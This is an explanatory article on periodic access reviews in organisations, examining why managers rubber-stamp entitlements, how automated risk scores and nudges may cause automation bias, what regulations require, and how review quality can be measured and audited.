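# Automation bias in access reviews: why managers rubber-stamp entitlements and whether risk-scored recommendations help

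## What an access review is and where automated advice enters

An access review is a periodic check in which a reviewer decides whether staff should keep each permission they hold. Practitioners also call it certification or recertification. Organisations hold these reviews because people request new permissions when they need them but seldom give up old ones, so access accumulates. The reviewer is usually a line manager, an application owner or an administrator.

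Reviewers remove very little access. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research on one real case in which they revoked 1.2% of what they reviewed. Some review software now attaches risk scores and suggested decisions to the access rights under review. This may make managers more careful, or they may accept the suggestions without checking them.

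### One employee, two departments

Maria, an invented employee, works in accounts payable. Her account in the finance system can view invoices, enter them and approve payments. Each of these is an entitlement, which is one permission held by one account. Administrators rarely grant entitlements one at a time. Instead, they bundle them into a role, in this case "accounts payable clerk", and assign the role to Maria.

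The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2022) adopts the international guidance on security controls, ISO/IEC 27002, unchanged. The guidance favours roles partly because they make reviews easier to manage than long lists of single rights. But a manager who sees only a role's name may not realise that it includes the right to approve payments.

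Maria then moves to procurement. Her new manager requests the right to create suppliers in the finance system, and she gets it the same day. Nobody requests the removal of her old role, and for a few weeks she uses it to help her former team. Six months later she can still approve payments. Neither right looks alarming alone, but together they let her create a fake supplier and approve a payment to it.

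Under the principle of least privilege, people should hold only the access their work requires. STIG Viewer's *Least Privilege* reproduces the wording of NIST, the US standards agency, which describes this as access "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks". Maria's work no longer requires her payment right, so it is an excessive entitlement.

In principle, somebody should have caught this when she moved. ISO/IEC 27002 advises organisations to review and adjust a person's access rights before any change of job. It also warns against setting up a new user by cloning a colleague's account, which copies the colleague's surplus access too. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards, calls for organisations to notify account managers within a set time when a user transfers. Under its published *Access Management Policy*,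 the software company GitLab adds or withdraws access when an employee transfers to another job. The access review is meant to catch whatever these routines miss.

### A campaign, step by step

A campaign is one round of an access review, with a scope, assigned reviewers and a deadline. GitLab's *Access Review Procedure* describes one from start to finish.

The compliance staff first choose which systems to review, based on how critical each is to the business and why, for instance because an outside certification depends on it. The same factors affect how often they repeat the review. They review all users annually and privileged users, such as administrators, quarterly. Applications in scope for the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on company accounts, get a full review every quarter, while some other systems are reviewed every two or three years.

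GitLab has a separate process for people who have left. A tool compares each system's list of accounts with the personnel database, and staff open a removal request for any account whose owner no longer works there. That check needs hardly any judgement. Maria's case needs more because she is still an employee and her account is in order. Only someone who understands both her new job and the old permission can tell that she no longer needs it.

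Choosing a reviewer is difficult because the reviewer needs to know both what a user's job involves and what each permission allows. GitLab involves the system's owner, the users' managers or both, depending on how many users the system has. It expects the owner to know which roles and departments should have access. A manager is more likely than the owner to know what a particular person does, but less likely to know what the system's permissions allow.

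The reviewer then receives a list. GitLab names six useful fields for each line:

- account name
- user name
- email address
- level of permission
- date of creation
- date of last access

It concedes that some systems cannot supply all six. None of the six records why anybody granted the access. Whoever exports the list also attaches evidence of how and when they produced it, with a row count where possible, because a review cannot catch an account that the export left out.

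Deciding whether to approve access takes little effort. According to the *Lumos Access Reviews Guide*, GitLab's guide to its review tool, the reviewer gets a Slack message or email, opens the application and approves, rejects or modifies the accounts, in bulk if they like. They can add a note to any line for the auditors.

Reviews that serve as audit evidence are due ten business days after launch. Reminders go out five and three days before the deadline. Two days before, the reviewer's own manager and the head of security compliance are also told about the delay, and on the due date the matter goes to the chief information security officer. All of this presses reviewers to finish, and the reminders stop whether they weigh each of sixty items or select all sixty and press "approve".

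At GitLab, a reviewer's approval closes the item, but a rejection starts a second check, in which the employee's manager has seven calendar days to confirm or dispute that the access can be removed. If the manager and the reviewer cannot agree in that time, GitLab removes the access. If the risk is too high, it removes the access immediately and lets the employee apply again. The procedure therefore favours removal, but only once a reviewer has raised a doubt. The compliance team opens a removal request, which the system's owner or the IT department carries out.

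Some removals also need what GitLab calls a lookback, a check on whether anyone used the access while it was inappropriate. Maria's removal would probably need one, because one of GitLab's examples is a role that conflicts with a person's duties and their access elsewhere. The simplest version compares her last login with the date she should have lost the right. If she logged in after that date, somebody has to go through what she did.

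The campaign record then needs proof that each removal was made, such as a screenshot or a new user list, along with the results of any lookback. GitLab aims to finish within a month of exporting the list, before the data go stale. A removal not completed by the end of the quarter counts against the review, even if the reviewer flagged the access on time.

### What the rules require

Organisations conduct many access reviews because outside rules call for them. Of the six rules they commonly cite, PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) set a maximum interval between reviews. ISO 27001, the NIST catalogue and the EU's NIS2 rules for digital providers require reviews but do not specify how often. Sarbanes-Oxley does not mention access reviews.

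Under requirement 7.2.4 of PCI DSS version 4, reproduced on the reference site myctrl.tools, organisations must review all user accounts and their privileges, including suppliers' accounts, at least once every six months. They must also deal with any inappropriate access and have management acknowledge that access remains appropriate. The requirement was a recommendation until 31 March 2025 and has been mandatory since. According to Cloudaware's *All access by application and system accounts and related access privileges*, accounts that belong to programs fall under requirement 7.2.5.1, and the organisation's own risk analysis determines how often they are reviewed.

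DORA applies to banks, insurers and other financial firms. Article 21 of its technical standards requires them to provide for an "update of access rights where changes are necessary" at least once a year, or at least every six months for systems that support critical or important functions (EUR-Lex). The article uses the word "update", not "review", but a firm can hardly know which rights need changing without reviewing them.

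ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, is less specific. Control 5.18 in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 27001* (2022) calls for organisations to review access rights according to their own policy but sets no review interval.

NIST's control AC-2 calls for a review of accounts but leaves the frequency blank for each organisation to fill in. Bodies that adopt NIST's catalogue can fill it in for their members. The US rules for criminal justice information, for example, specify "at least annually", according to myctrl.tools. Under AC-2, reviewers check whether accounts comply with the organisation's requirements for managing them. A companion control, AC-6(7), is closer to Maria's problem. In the version reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Review of User Privileges*, reviewers check whether a privilege is still needed.

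NIS2 is a directive, so organisations find their specific obligations in national law (Galvão, Coelho and Campos, 2026, *Complying with Cybersecurity Legislation*). The EU has also issued a regulation with detailed requirements for certain digital providers. Its annex, available on EUR-Lex, requires them to review access rights "at planned intervals", adjust them after organisational changes and document the results. The same duty applies to privileged accounts.

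Sarbanes-Oxley fits least well, although Baumer and colleagues list it among the regulations behind periodic reviews. Section 404 of the Act only requires management to assess each year whether the company's controls over financial reporting work, and an access review is one such control. GitLab's quarterly schedule is its own practice and not a requirement of the Act.

None of these provisions describes how a reviewer should reach a decision. An organisation can complete every review on schedule and document every result even if its managers haven't read what they were asked to review.

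### Where the advice comes in

Rubber-stamping means approving entitlements, for whatever reason, without judging whether each is needed. One possible reason is approval fatigue, in which reviewers take less care after many repeated approval requests. A manager who isn't fatigued may also rubber-stamp because they don't know what an entitlement labelled "FIN_AP_07" permits.

Automated advice enters between the list and the decision, and it can influence the decision more or less strongly. For Maria's payment right, the software might show only a risk score, a number or grade that estimates how likely the entitlement is to be excessive, how harmful its misuse would be, or both. It might add a recommendation to keep or remove the right, or it might preselect "remove" as the default. In all three cases, the manager can still choose either answer. Baumer and colleagues class highlighting and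 preselection as digital nudges, which are screen features that steer a choice without removing the alternatives.

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than it deserves. It produces two kinds of error, which human factors researchers call commission and omission.

An error of commission is following wrong advice. Suppose the software recommends keeping Maria's payment right because she used it last month, when she was covering for a former colleague. Her manager knows that she has changed jobs but clicks "keep" anyway, which is a wrongful approval. Following wrong advice can also lead to a wrongful removal. Suppose the software recommends removing a right that an accountant uses once a year to close the books, and the manager agrees. The accountant discovers the error in December.

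In an error of omission, the reviewer misses a problem because the software did not flag it. Here Maria's manager has sixty items to review, three of them flagged in red. He studies those three carefully and approves the other fifty-seven in bulk, including the payment right. He took the absence of a flag as a sign that the payment right was safe, although the software had made no suggestion about it.

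The ten access management specialists whom Baumer and colleagues interviewed saw both dangers, though they didn't use these terms. They expected preselected answers to save work, but worried that reviewers would accept them without further thought, turning a wrong default into a systematic error. They were more favorable toward highlighting. One suggested that overloaded reviewers could give careful attention to only the highlighted items, as a trade-off for efficiency. Another cautioned that the result would depend entirely on the quality of the highlighting. These are practitioners' opinions, not measurements, but the first suggestion fairly describes how an error of omission happens. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the software leaves unmarked.

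### Three managers who approve everything

A high approval rate can come from quite different behaviour. Imagine three managers who each receive sixty items and approve all sixty.

The first manager gets no automated advice. She selects every line and presses "approve". This is rubber-stamping, but it is not automation bias, because there is no automated advice to over-trust. The second manager's software recommends "keep" on every line, and he accepts them all without reading them. This is also rubber-stamping, and it is automation bias because he does it out of misplaced trust in the software. The third manager runs a stable team whose jobs have not changed in years. She reviews the list properly and approves everything because she finds that her people need it all.

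The three logs may look the same, but the managers differ in what would change their answers. If Maria's old payment right were on each list, the first manager would approve it, the second would follow the software's suggestion, and the third would remove it whatever the software suggested. Good advice would therefore improve the first manager's decisions only if she began to read it, and she might then simply follow it as the second does, whose reviews can never be better than the software behind them. The third has little to gain from advice except time.

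A manager can make correct decisions without being careful. Specialists interviewed by Baumer and colleagues estimated that, on average, 22.8% of entitlements in mid-sized and large organisations are excessive. If that estimate is roughly right, a manager who approves everything without checking is still right about three items in four.

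## How to tell whether reviewers are rubber-stamping

A campaign's approval rate depends on how much access was excessive to begin with and how well reviewers recognised it, and the log records neither. If reviewers remove 2% of entitlements, they may have found every excessive one in an organisation where 2% were excessive, or only one in ten where 20% were. The log also doesn't show whether any removals were mistakes.

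To learn more, an auditor has to establish whether people really need the access, at least for a sample of entitlements.

### Measuring the quality of a review

Baumer and colleagues use a confusion matrix to describe the problem, comparing the permissions people have with the permissions they should have. It covers every possible pairing of a person and a permission, including permissions the person doesn't hold.

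Suppose Maria's new department has ten people and the finance system has ten permissions, so there are 100 possible pairings of person and permission. The staff hold 40 of these. They need 30, and the other ten are left over from earlier jobs and projects. Nobody lacks a permission they need.

| | Person holds it | Person does not hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Person should have it | 30 | 0 |
| Person should not have it | 10 | 60 |

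Three measures follow from the table:

- The false discovery rate is the share of entitlements people hold that are excessive. Here it is 10 out of 40, or 25%. Before the review, it is the same thing as the base rate.
- The false omission rate is the share of pairings people do not hold but should. Here it is 0 out of 60.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of two other shares: how much of the access that people should have they do have (30 out of 30), and how much of the access that they should not have they indeed lack (60 out of 70). Here it is 92.9%.

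Three hypothetical reviewers each receive the 40 entitlements. The first approves everything. The second removes eight, of which six are excessive and two are needed. The third also removes eight but picks them at random, so on average two are excessive and six are needed.

| | Approves all | Removes eight after checking | Removes eight at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 100% | 80% | 80% |
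| Catch rate | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| False discovery rate afterwards | 25% | 12.5% | 25% |
| False omission rate afterwards | 0% | 2.9% | 8.8% |
| Balanced accuracy afterwards | 92.9% | 93.8% | 84.3% |

The second and third reviewers have the same approval rate, but only the second has made the department safer. The third removed needed and excessive access in proportion to how common each was, so a quarter of the remaining access is still excessive, and several colleagues can no longer do their work.

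Baumer and colleagues count a review as an improvement if it lowers the false discovery rate without lowering balanced accuracy. Without the second condition, a reviewer could succeed by removing all access, which would leave no excessive access but cut balanced accuracy to 50%. By this standard, the second reviewer succeeds and the other two fail.

Calculating any of these figures requires knowing which ten entitlements are excessive. Researchers know this when they have invented the department themselves, but Baumer and colleagues point out that a real organisation doesn't have that information.

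### A campaign with 71,464 decisions

The 1.2% removal rate cited at the start comes from a single campaign, which Groll, Kern and colleagues (2021) analysed in *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling*. The campaign took place at a European company that has more than 15,000 employees and reviews access every quarter. It covered 10,891 employees and 1,623 permissions in 13 applications, and the 855 reviewers had an average of about 84 decisions each.

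| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 67,116 | 93.9% |
| Removed | 887 | 1.2% |
| Undecided | 3,461 | 4.8% |
| Total due | 71,464 | |

Reviewers approved 93.9% of the items, and about four-fifths of the remaining 6.1% were left undecided rather than rejected. Groll and colleagues say this is not unusual in a campaign of this size, because reviewers fall ill or run into technical problems. When reviewers did make a decision, they kept the access 98.7% of the time. They removed about one entitlement per reviewer.

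Groll and colleagues expected reviewers to approve far more entitlements than they removed, because most entitlements are correct. Baumer and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, see the result as a failure, because they would have expected reviewers to remove about a fifth. Both can be right, because even if a fifth of all entitlements were excessive, a good reviewer would still approve most of them. The dispute is about how many of the 67,116 approvals were for excessive entitlements.

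The expected fifth comes from the ten specialists' estimates, which averaged 22.8%. If that rate applied to this company, about 16,300 of the 71,464 entitlements would have been excessive. Even if all 887 removals were correct, the reviewers would have caught only about 5% of the excessive entitlements, and the share of entitlements that were excessive would have fallen only from 22.8% to 21.8%.

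But Baumer and colleagues asked the specialists about mid-sized and large organisations in general, not about this company. They found the specialists through personal and professional contacts, and most were consultants, who may see more troubled organisations than healthy ones. The standard deviation of the specialists' answers, 6.4 percentage points, measures how much they disagreed, not how accurate they were.

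The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact base rate. If 10% of entitlements were excessive, the reviewers would have caught at most an eighth of them, and if 5% were, at most a quarter. They could have caught nearly all of them only if the base rate was close to 1.2%. A company that reviews access every quarter might have a low base rate because earlier campaigns cleared out the excess. But if those campaigns also removed about 1%, they can't have cleared out much.

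The campaign's size also affects which measure is useful. With 10,891 employees and 1,623 permissions, there are about 17.7 million possible pairings, of which employees held only 0.4%. Employees already lack nearly all the access they shouldn't have, so balanced accuracy hardly responds to excess. If 22.8% of the entitlements were excessive and reviewers removed all of those and no others, balanced accuracy would rise by less than 0.05 percentage points. It would fall by half a percentage point if they wrongly removed 1% of the needed entitlements. For a campaign like this, the catch rate and the share of needed access that reviewers remove are much easier to interpret.

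### What auditors found when they asked again

An organisation can measure its base rate of unneeded access by drawing a sample and asking people who know. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration did this at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, in 2004 and 2005, and reported the results in *Managers and System Administrators Need to Limit Employees’ Access to Computer Systems* (2005). Its auditors chose five systems, sampled 652 employees with active accounts and asked the employees' managers whether each still needed access. The managers said no for 139 of them (21%).

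This is close to the specialists' average, but partly by luck. The share ranged from 4% in one system to 49% in another. The auditors took similar-sized samples from each system, although the one with the highest share had far more users than the rest. If the samples were representative of their systems, weighting them by number of users would raise the overall figure to about 39%.

The auditors also counted accounts rather than individual entitlements, so their count misses permissions that an employee doesn't need within an account they do need, like Maria's. Of the 139 people counted, 54 had left the agency, and a comparison with personnel records would have found them. Another 47 had transferred, and 38 had stayed in their jobs while their duties changed. Access reviews are meant to catch cases like these 85, who made up 13% of the sample.

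The agency already required managers to review their employees' access every year. Yet when an auditor asked about a particular account, the managers could say that the employee no longer needed it. They had some of the knowledge that a review depends on, but the annual review had not drawn it out. The auditor's question was easier than the one most reviewers face, because a manager can say whether an employee still uses a tax collection system without knowing what any particular permission in it allows.

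These figures are two decades old, but the problem with transfers also occurs outside the tax agency. According to Executive Gov, a US trade publication, an inspector general's audit of Customs and Border Protection found that 17% of employees who had moved to new positions kept access they no longer needed. The agency could not verify that the required periodic reviews had been done.

An organisation can use the same approach to check a campaign it has just finished, by drawing a random sample of approved entitlements and asking what current task requires each one. Someone other than the approving manager should also answer, because the manager may want to defend the decision. If about a fifth of approvals are wrong, a sample of 300 would estimate that share to within about five percentage points. This measures the false discovery rate directly and takes far less work than repeating the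 campaign.

### Figures from the industry

Newer figures come from review-software vendors and commentators, and none comes with a dataset like that of Groll and colleagues. In KuppingerCole's *Beyond the Rubber Stamp* (2026), a conference talk, Lori Robinson, a vice president at the software company SailPoint, said that typical customers revoke less than 2% of the access they review. Robinson gave no sample or method. SailPoint also has a commercial interest, since the talk argued for replacing most reviews with a newer approach that the company offers. Still, SailPoint has sold access reviews for years, so it has little reason to exaggerate how badly they work, and the figure is consistent with the European campaign's results.

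Robinson also said of reviewing the SailPoint team's access, "I skim it and I approve." Although this comes from only one person, it is better evidence of rubber-stamping than the 2% because it describes how the reviewer reached the decision.

The talk also argued that users must have too much access, because companies approve 85% to 90% of access requests and later revoke almost none of what they grant. Those two rates alone don't show this. If approvers were careful and nobody's job ever changed, almost no access would need to be revoked. The argument also needs evidence that the original approvals were careless or that users' access needs change, and the tax agency's audit provides some evidence that they change.

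Two other widely repeated figures are that reviewers approve over 95% of access and spend fewer than ten seconds on each decision. *Access Review and Certification Best Practices* (Gupta, 2026) attributes both to "studies" but names none. The approval figure is at least consistent with the European campaign. The decision time has no such support, so it isn't a reliable benchmark.

Gupta also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that removal rates below 5% almost certainly indicate rubber-stamping, while healthy programmes remove 10% to 20%. These thresholds have no source either, and a careful manager of a stable team would be wrongly judged by them. According to Gupta, some organisations even require reviewers to remove a minimum share, typically 3% to 5%. Gupta calls this controversial and advises setting the quota below the natural removal rate. But an organisation that knew its natural removal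 rate would not need a quota to detect rubber-stamping. A reviewer can also meet any quota by choosing lines at random, as the third reviewer did in the example above.

Surveys of managers measure how well they think their access reviews work. *Access Review Statistics* (Chowdhury, 2025) reports a survey by the software vendor Zluri of 215 leaders at US companies with 500 to 5,000 employees. Of these leaders, 96% said their access reviews were "very" or "somewhat" effective at enforcing policy. The share who answered "very" was 68% at companies with fully automated reviews, 49% where reviews were manual and 44% where they were partly automated.

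All the respondents had some say over their companies' access reviews, so they were partly judging their own work. The survey did not collect approval rates or check any decisions. Also, 92% of the respondents attributed at least some of their companies' security breaches to over-permissive access, which is hard to reconcile with such confidence in the reviews meant to remove it.

### Letting reviewers' decisions check one another

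Sampling can estimate how many approvals are wrong, but it is an inefficient way to find individual wrong approvals. Groll and colleagues developed a method that searches a finished campaign for suspect approvals. They started with questions from a security company's customers, including how to tell whether reviewers were working carefully enough.

The idea comes from crowd labelling, in which many people sort a large set of items into categories, as when Galaxy Zoo volunteers classify galaxies by shape. Organisers also need to know whose answers to trust, so they usually show the same item to several people and compare their answers. In an access review, only one person normally decides on each entitlement, so there is no second answer to compare.

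A method by the researchers Geva and Saar-Tsechansky avoids this problem by predicting what the other people would have said. To apply it to an access review, you first train a separate statistical model on each reviewer's decisions. The model uses attributes such as the employee's job title to learn which permissions the reviewer tends to keep or remove for which employees. It can then predict what the reviewer would have decided about an entitlement they never saw.

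The software checks an approval by taking a vote among the models of all the other reviewers. It excludes the model of the reviewer who made the decision because that model would mostly repeat the reviewer's habits. The result stands in for the correct answer, which nobody knows. Geva and Saar-Tsechansky used such votes to rank people by how often they agreed with the rest. Groll and colleagues wanted to find individual approvals that the other reviewers would probably have rejected.

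The first version was useless because its models recommended keeping almost everything. One reason was that 93.9% of the training decisions were approvals, and a model trained almost entirely on approvals will usually predict approval.

Many of the models also voted on cases for which they had no relevant data. A model of a marketing manager's decisions might have to vote on whether a software developer should have access to an application that nobody in marketing uses. In such cases, it would default to "keep". Other models were based on reviewers who had made very few decisions, sometimes only one, and these often outvoted the few models with good evidence for "remove".

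The researchers weighted each model by its experience with similar cases. The software counts how many attributes of the decisions behind a model match those of the entitlement in question, then converts the count into a weight with an S-shaped function. Models with few matches get a weight near zero. Above a certain level, further matches add little, so a reviewer with thousands of relevant decisions doesn't far outweigh one with hundreds. Groll (2025), in *Sustainable Compliance in Identity and Access Management*, adds that models below a minimum level of experience are excluded from the vote.

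The quality score of an approval is then the weighted share of the votes in its favour:

quality = total weight of the models that vote "keep" ÷ total weight of all the models that vote

If the score falls below a chosen threshold, the software marks the approval as suspect. A higher threshold produces more suspect approvals and probably more false alarms.

Suppose Maria's manager approves her old payment right and seven other models vote on it. Three of them were trained on plenty of data about procurement staff and the finance system. Two of these, with weights of 0.9 and 0.8, vote "remove", and the third, with a weight of 0.7, votes "keep". The other four come from unrelated departments, have weights of 0.1 each, and all vote "keep". In a simple count, five of the seven models (71%) vote "keep", which would clear a threshold of 0.6. With weights, the "keep" votes add up to 1.1 out of 2.8,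 a score of 0.39, so the software marks the approval as suspect.

This works only because two other reviewers had removed similar rights from similar people. Had they also left old payment rights in place, their models would have voted "keep" and the approval would not have been flagged. The method finds reviewers who are less careful than their colleagues. In a company where everybody rubber-stamps, the models would have no careful decisions to learn from, and the software would flag very little.

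### Thirty-three suspect approvals

Groll and colleagues tested the weighted version on one large application from the campaign, which accounted for 36,181 decisions (34,744 approvals, 383 removals and 1,054 undecided). Using three attributes and a threshold of 0.6, the software marked 33 approvals as suspect, about one in a thousand. The researchers examined each one with staff from the company and the security firm and confirmed that 30 were wrong.

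The 91% is the method's precision, the share of its warnings that were correct. It doesn't measure how many wrong approvals the method missed, because nobody examined the approvals it had not marked. If only 2% of the 34,744 approvals were wrong, there would have been about 695 errors, and the 30 confirmed cases would be about 4% of them. The researchers set a strict threshold to keep the experts' list short. They expected a looser one to find more cases but also raise more false alarms.

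There are also reasons to be cautious about the 91%. The researchers developed the method on data from the same campaign, so it may do worse elsewhere. The experts knew the software had marked every case they reviewed, which may have inclined them to agree. Some of the cases were also related, so the 30 mistakes were not all independent.

One such group involved two employees who had left the company the previous month. Their manager knew this and marked their permissions for removal, but four were on another reviewer's list. That reviewer, a system administrator, didn't know the employees had left and wrongly approved all four.

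The administrator may have rubber-stamped these items, but more careful reading would have helped only if the list showed that the employees had left. The company's experts valued these findings because they pointed to a fault in how information reached reviewers, which would keep causing errors no matter who did the reviewing. In other cases, the experts thought reviewers had pressed the wrong button or decided too hastily.

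This makes the method more useful for diagnosis than for measurement. An organisation can learn what to repair from a few dozen well-chosen mistakes, but it needs a random sample that includes approvals the software rates as safe to learn how common mistakes are. The organisation can also plant test items with known answers in the list.

### Signs in reviewers' behaviour

Looking at how reviewers work takes less effort. Baumer and colleagues suggest flagging those who finish implausibly quickly or give the same answer to every item, partly because the fastest participants in their experiment made more mistakes. They don't recommend throwing out these reviews, since a manager may simply be quick or may be right to approve everything, but an organisation could ask a second person to check the decisions.

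They also suggest asking reviewers how well they think they did, because participants in the experiment judged their own performance fairly accurately. That might not carry over to a real campaign, because the participants were students with nothing to lose by admitting they had done badly, while a manager would be admitting it to the people who audit the review.

Research on software development shows how hard it is to tell from a log whether reviewers are being careful. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who check code written by AI agents before it becomes part of a project. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half.

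The researchers considered three explanations. Reviewers might have learned from experience that the agents' code deserved more trust, felt pressure to approve because of a growing backlog, or fallen into a habit of approving. The approval rate fits all three. General leniency was less likely, because approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same period. The later changes were also no smaller, so size did not make them easier to approve.

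To narrow down the explanations, Yu and colleagues also counted the comments that reviewers attached to particular lines of code. Comments per review fell by 22%, from 1.01 in the earliest tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. They fell most among the reviewers whose approval rates had risen most. The researchers conclude that habit is the most likely explanation, since a reviewer with well-founded trust would approve more often but look just as closely.

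The evidence is weaker than it seems. Reviewers often comment to object, so those who find fewer problems will write fewer comments, however closely they read. The researchers also had no measure of whether the agents' code had improved, and they acknowledge that if it had, the rise in approvals would have been reasonable. Notes in an access review are similarly weak evidence of care, because managers are more likely to explain a removal than an approval.

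Elapsed time was also misleading. The median time between the submission of a change and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while comments declined. The researchers think it more likely that changes waited longer in a queue than that reviewers read them more carefully. An access review log has the same problem if it records only when a list arrived and when the manager submitted it. A manager who takes nine days may have spent two minutes reviewing. To find out, the organisation would have to record when the manager opened the list and how long each item was on the screen.

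## Why managers approve access by default

When auditors asked managers at the US tax agency about their accounts, the managers recognised that many were unneeded, so ignorance can't fully explain careless approvals. Managers may also approve access because removing it causes them more trouble, because existing access seems to need no justification, or because they are tired. Each cause calls for a different remedy.

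### What practitioners find difficult

In *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) used semi-structured interviews to find out what makes access reviews hard. They identified five difficulties: scale, technical complexity, the frequency of reviews, human error and exceptional cases.

The work grew out of a field study of 19 security practitioners. In the 2014 thesis *User-centered design of identity and access management systems*, Jaferian further analysed the study's interviews for what they revealed about access reviews and added a survey of 49 security practitioners. *Improving Access Review with AuthzMap*, from the researchers' laboratory, LERSSE, describes the interviewees as IT professionals. The five difficulties therefore mainly reflect how specialists see the task, and line managers might describe it differently. Interviews and surveys also can't show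 how much each difficulty affects the decisions.

Scale is the most obvious difficulty, but volume alone is a weak explanation for the 1.2% removal rate in the European campaign. According to Baumer and colleagues, a large organisation may have hundreds of reviewers and hundreds of thousands of entitlements. A manager with twelve staff who hold twenty entitlements each has 240 lines to review, which takes four hours at a minute per line. Reviewers in the European campaign averaged about 84 decisions each, which would take less than an hour and a half per quarter at the same pace.

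A minute is enough only if the reviewer understands the line. Baumer and colleagues call the second difficulty "lack of knowledge" rather than technical complexity. Roles and permissions may have uninformative names and no useful description, and the people who know what they allow may be spread across several departments or have left. Reviewers then guess, and they tend to keep the access. Jaferian and colleagues concluded that a reviewer has to understand the users, their jobs, their access rights and the history of the access policy. GitLab's six fields cover the users and their rights fairly well but contain almost nothing about their jobs or the policy's history.

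Frequent access reviews can lead to even more frequent ones. Reviewing access isn't a manager's main job, yet the requests keep coming, so some managers don't take part and the review fails. Baumer and colleagues report that some organisations then hold reviews quarterly when only a yearly one is required, hoping that at least one will succeed. Managers who were already ignoring requests then receive four times as many.

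Surplus access can look legitimate because employees sometimes need extra access temporarily, whether to cover for a colleague on leave or for a training course or test. A manager who notices an unusual entitlement can usually think of a reason like this, but rarely has a record that would confirm it or rule it out.

Human error, by contrast, describes the result more than the cause. Simple slips should include both wrongful approvals and wrongful removals, but the European reviewers' mistakes must have been mostly approvals, so something must have pushed them towards keeping access. If 5% of the entitlements they decided on were excessive, wrongful approvals would have outnumbered wrongful removals by almost four to one, even if all 887 removals were mistakes.

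Managers' accounts suggest that uncertainty doesn't always lead them to approve access. *User resistance to the access review component of sailpoint identityiq by managers* (2022), a master's dissertation from the University of the Witwatersrand, studies a South African bank where some managers didn't complete their reviews. Interviews with managers pointed to four reasons: they feared making a mistake, found the software hard to use, expected no consequences if they skipped the review, and saw little value in it. One manager would rather leave a review unfinished than approve access they didn't understand.

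These managers lacked the same knowledge, but they could ignore the request with few consequences. Where reminders escalate, as at GitLab, approving everything is easier than ignoring them.

### Who pays for a mistake

An employee who wrongly loses access usually notices the next time they need it, and they know whom to complain to. *How users bypass access control*, a study of 118 people's experiences at a multinational company, found that authorisation problems significantly reduced productivity, often because changes to access took a long time or inexperienced people made the decisions. Employees responded by getting around the controls, for example by sharing passwords. A wrongful removal can therefore weaken security too, if a colleague lends the employee a login.

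A wrongful approval rarely draws complaints, because employees seldom object to having too much access. If somebody misuses the access years later, the reviewer can point to whoever granted it and to everyone who approved it in earlier reviews. For *Real life challenges in access-control management* (2009), Bauer, Cranor and colleagues interviewed thirteen administrators who managed access to file systems or physical spaces. They found that several people made and implemented the policies, and that the people who set a policy were not the ones who implemented it. This makes it harder to hold any one person responsible, although the researchers didn't study access reviews or measure blame.

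The consequences are different for the organisation. Baumer and colleagues observe that removing access may briefly interrupt work, whereas wrongly approving it leaves a security risk in place. The following example, which uses invented amounts, shows how a manager can act sensibly in their own interest and still make a poor decision for the organisation.

| | Cost to the manager | Cost to the organisation |
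|---|---|---|
| Checking one entitlement | $10 | $10 |
| One wrongful removal | $60 | $200 |
| One wrongful approval | $5 | $200 |

A check takes ten minutes of the manager's time, which costs $10 at a dollar a minute. A wrongful removal takes the manager an hour to put right, which costs $60, and the employee's lost work brings the organisation's total cost to $200. A wrongful approval has a one in 1,000 chance of leading to a loss of $200,000 before the next review, so its expected cost to the organisation is also $200. If the loss occurs, the manager's share of the blame is as bad for them as losing $5,000, so the expected cost to the manager is $5.

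Maria's department holds 40 entitlements, of which ten are excessive. The manager has three simple strategies:

| | Cost to the manager | Cost to the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Approve all 40 unchecked | $50 | $2,000 |
| Check all 40 and decide correctly | $400 | $400 |
| Remove all 40 unchecked | $1,800 | $6,000 |

The manager does best by approving everything, which costs the organisation five times as much as checking would.

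The general rule needs four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that an entitlement is excessive, *A* the cost of a wrongful approval, *R* the cost of a wrongful removal and *c* the cost of a check. Then the expected costs per entitlement are:

- approving unchecked: *p* × *A*
- removing unchecked: (1 − *p*) × *R*
- checking first: *c*

When a quarter of the entitlements are excessive, approving an entitlement unchecked costs the manager $1.25 and the organisation $50 on average. The manager therefore gains from a check only if it takes less than 75 seconds, while the organisation would benefit from a check of up to 50 minutes.

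The costs also determine how sure someone must be that access is excessive before removing it without a check. Removal has a lower expected cost than approval when *p* is greater than *R* ÷ (*R* + *A*), which is 50% for the organisation and 92% for the manager. If reliable software rated an entitlement as 80% likely to be excessive, removing it would be better for the organisation, but a manager who considered only their own costs would keep it.

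The manager's best answer depends on the costs. If restoring access took five minutes instead of an hour, a wrongful removal would cost the manager $5 and the threshold would fall from 92% to 50%. Auditing approvals afterwards would also lower the threshold, by raising the cost of a wrongful approval. If auditors re-examined one approval in ten and each mistake they found caused the manager $100 of trouble, a wrongful approval would cost the manager $15 instead of $5. The threshold would fall from 92% to 80%, and a check of up to three minutes and 45 seconds would be worthwhile.

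Approving everything can also be right for the organisation. At these prices, a ten-minute check isn't worth doing when fewer than 5% of entitlements are excessive. In one of the tax agency's five systems, managers said only 4% of the sampled employees no longer needed access.

Real managers are probably less selfish than the one in this example. Many care about their employer's security, and some would be ashamed to approve a list they hadn't read. The example shows only that a manager can approve everything without being lazy or confused.

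### Access that already exists

Another possible cause is status quo bias, which the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser described in 1988. People are more likely to choose an option if they already have it. In one of their experiments, participants imagined inheriting a large sum and chose among several investments. Some inherited cash, while others inherited money already mostly in one of the investments. The options were otherwise the same, but people chose an investment more often when the money was already in it.

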